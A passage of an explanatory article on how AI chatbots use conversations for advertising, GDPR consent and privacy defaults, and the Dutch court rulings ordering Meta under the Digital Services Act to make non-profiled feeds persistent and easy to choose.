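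Meta argued that using the chats would make adverts and posts more relevant. Someone who talks to the chatbot about hiking might see adverts for outdoor gear or suggestions for local groups, according to Business Today's *Meta to use AI chat data for ads and posts* (2025). Fortune's *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025) reports that Meta would automatically leave out some conversations, and all those from before 16 December.

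OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below replies for adults on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adverts do not influence the replies and advertisers do not see users' chats. OpenAI also keeps adverts away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

The table shows what happens when a user does nothing. The entry for American users relies on Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), a blog post that describes personalisation as on by default at launch.

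| Service | If the user does nothing | What she can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, at the December 2025 launch | Meta uses her chats to choose adverts | Nothing, unless she avoids the chatbot |
| ChatGPT in the United States, Free and Go | Adverts can draw on her current chat, past chats, memories and responses to earlier adverts | Personalisation |
| ChatGPT in the European Union, Free and Go | Adverts draw on her current chat and limited details such as rough location | Personalisation, which needs her agreement before it starts |

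Turning personalisation off does not remove adverts, because ChatGPT still matches them to the current chat. Users can avoid adverts by paying for Plus or Pro. Free users can also switch to a version without adverts, but they get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. Go subscribers, who already pay, have to upgrade or return to the Free plan.

The grant writer can stop OpenAI from using her past chats and memories for advertising without turning memory off. She might be glad that ChatGPT remembers her rejected application but not want to see adverts for writing courses because of it. If she never opens the advertising settings, OpenAI can use the same profile for both memory and advertising.

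WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* describes another setting, which lets OpenAI send identifiers such as email addresses to advertising platforms to promote its own products. The setting was on in both free accounts WIRED tested.

OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free and cheap access. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* cites a report that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users paid for Plus or Pro, so most users rely on someone else to cover the cost. This is a reason to show adverts, but it doesn't show that users want OpenAI to use their past conversations to choose which ones they see. Clara Westbrook, a data protection lawyer quoted by Digiday, worried that people might feel pressured to pay to keep their data from being used for adverts.

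### How European law changed the advertising settings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use the data without asking if its reason outweighs the effect on people's rights.

Meta spent years trying to avoid asking for consent to behavioural adverts on its social networks. It first argued that the adverts were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then claimed a legitimate interest in using people's data for the adverts, but after a ruling by the EU's top court and a ban that began in Norway, it had to ask for consent.

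OpenAI announced adverts for 31 European countries in August 2026. Users would get a prompt asking for consent before personalised adverts began, and those who declined would see adverts based on the current topic, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI's help page says personalised adverts are not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* explains that the prompt and this exclusion are parts of the same staged launch.

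Meta also left the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of its chatbot plan at first. The companies therefore set different defaults depending on where people lived, so the defaults they chose elsewhere were not technically necessary.

### A feed that switched itself back

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users reported that they had turned the training setting off and later found it on again. Others, several of them in the EU, said theirs had stayed off. The AI Downside collected these reports from an online discussion. OpenAI said it respected people's choices but did not explain the reports, which can't show how common the problem was or whether it was a bug.

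A Dutch court had already considered a feed setting that did not last. Facebook and Instagram users could switch from a profiled feed, which uses personal data to predict what will interest them, to one without profiling, such as a chronological feed. But the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved to another section, so users who wanted the other feed had to choose it again each time.

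In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Three provisions mattered, as CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains:

- **Article 25** bans "dark patterns", which are designs that mislead people or wear down their ability to choose.
- **Article 27(3)** requires platforms that offer several ways of ordering content to let users select their preferred one directly and easily, on the screen where the content appears.
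- **Article 38** requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. The judge reasoned that a user who moves between sections of an app has not deliberately cancelled her earlier choice, and that making her choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" (ruling quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

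The judge also examined the apps screen by screen. Instagram's home page let users switch feeds directly on iPhones and the web, but on Android the option was hidden behind the logo. Facebook users had to go through two menus to reach a chronological home feed. Facebook offered no feed without profiling for Reels, its short videos.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to make the option easy to reach on the screens it had found lacking. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The court refused other requests, such as a label on every profiled feed.

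### Delay and appeal

Bits of Freedom had wanted the changes before the Dutch parliamentary elections on 29 October. The day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December. It accepted that the changes affected the core of Meta's systems and needed security tests and approval from Apple and Google. It also judged that a quick temporary fix would carry greater risks.

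Meta had told the court that the work would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

One working day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding, but said it would contest it in full proceedings. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old maximum in only 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court also rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small downward arrow on Instagram was too obscure, because people commonly recognise the symbol as a menu.

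Bits of Freedom announced in May that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts.

The orders apply only in the Netherlands. The Dutch government told parliament that the court had interpreted existing EU rules and had not created a stricter national standard, according to an answer published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications site. Courts elsewhere could therefore reach the same conclusion, but they don't have to follow the Dutch ruling.

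### What the ruling changed for users

Meta's profiled feed is still the default. The ruling helps people who choose another feed, who may be few because most people never use ranking controls. Fabbri asks whether people will use their new control. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research into how often users switch to recommendations without profiling, which suggests that it lacked good figures.

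Figures from before the change would be misleading anyway. If a user chose the chronological feed and the app switched her back to the profiled one, her next hour of scrolling would count as use of the profiled feed. The company could then wrongly conclude that she preferred it.

Bits of Freedom (2025) argues that Meta steers people towards the profiled feed because it can show them more adverts based on their interests and behaviour. Chronological feeds reduced use in Meta's own experiments, which is consistent with that motive, but the evidence on whether they leave users better off is mixed. The court based its reasoning on people's freedom to choose how they receive information, even if some choose badly.

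### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the GDPR, which is separate from Article 25 of the DSA, requires that, by default, a company process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

If the grant writer asks an assistant to shorten a paragraph, the assistant needs the text, but the company doesn't need to keep it for five years to complete that task. The company can name model training as a separate purpose, though, and may need to keep her text longer for that. The rule then limits how much it takes for training, but doesn't determine whether training may begin before she agrees.

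Whether a company may preset a choice about data depends on its legal basis for using the data. Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action, and the regulation's introductory text excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. A switch that is already on is therefore a poor way to obtain consent. A company that relies on legitimate interest can start using data without consent, but it must be able to justify this and let people object.

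### Whether these rules reach assistants

The GDPR applies to assistants because they process personal data, including what people type about themselves. The DSA's rules on interface design are less likely to apply. Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers "online platforms", which spread users' information to the public. The law defines this as making the information available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties", which a private chat normally doesn't do.

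Even if an assistant counted as a platform, Article 25 of the DSA excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. A challenge to a pop-up like Anthropic's would therefore fit better under data protection or consumer law.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties this brings apply from January 2027. They include the Article 38 duty to offer an option without profiling, which covers very large search engines as well as platforms (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*).

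That duty could affect how AI assistants use memory. ChatGPT can use what it remembers about someone to write a better search query, for example by adding her diet when she looks for a restaurant. A regulator might treat the results as recommendations based on profiling and require an easy way to get results without profiling. But courts don't have to accept that reading, and it wouldn't cover the many conversations that involve no search.

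Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission based the designation on the 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function, who are only part of its European audience. It remains unclear whether the chat function will ever get its own designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may still have to examine the chat function when assessing the risks of search, because the law also covers "related systems".

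OpenAI will also have to include its advertising system in that assessment and publish a searchable record of adverts. Approved researchers will be able to request data for studies of risks to the public. If a study needed it, that data could include how many people changed a default and how many later found it changed back.
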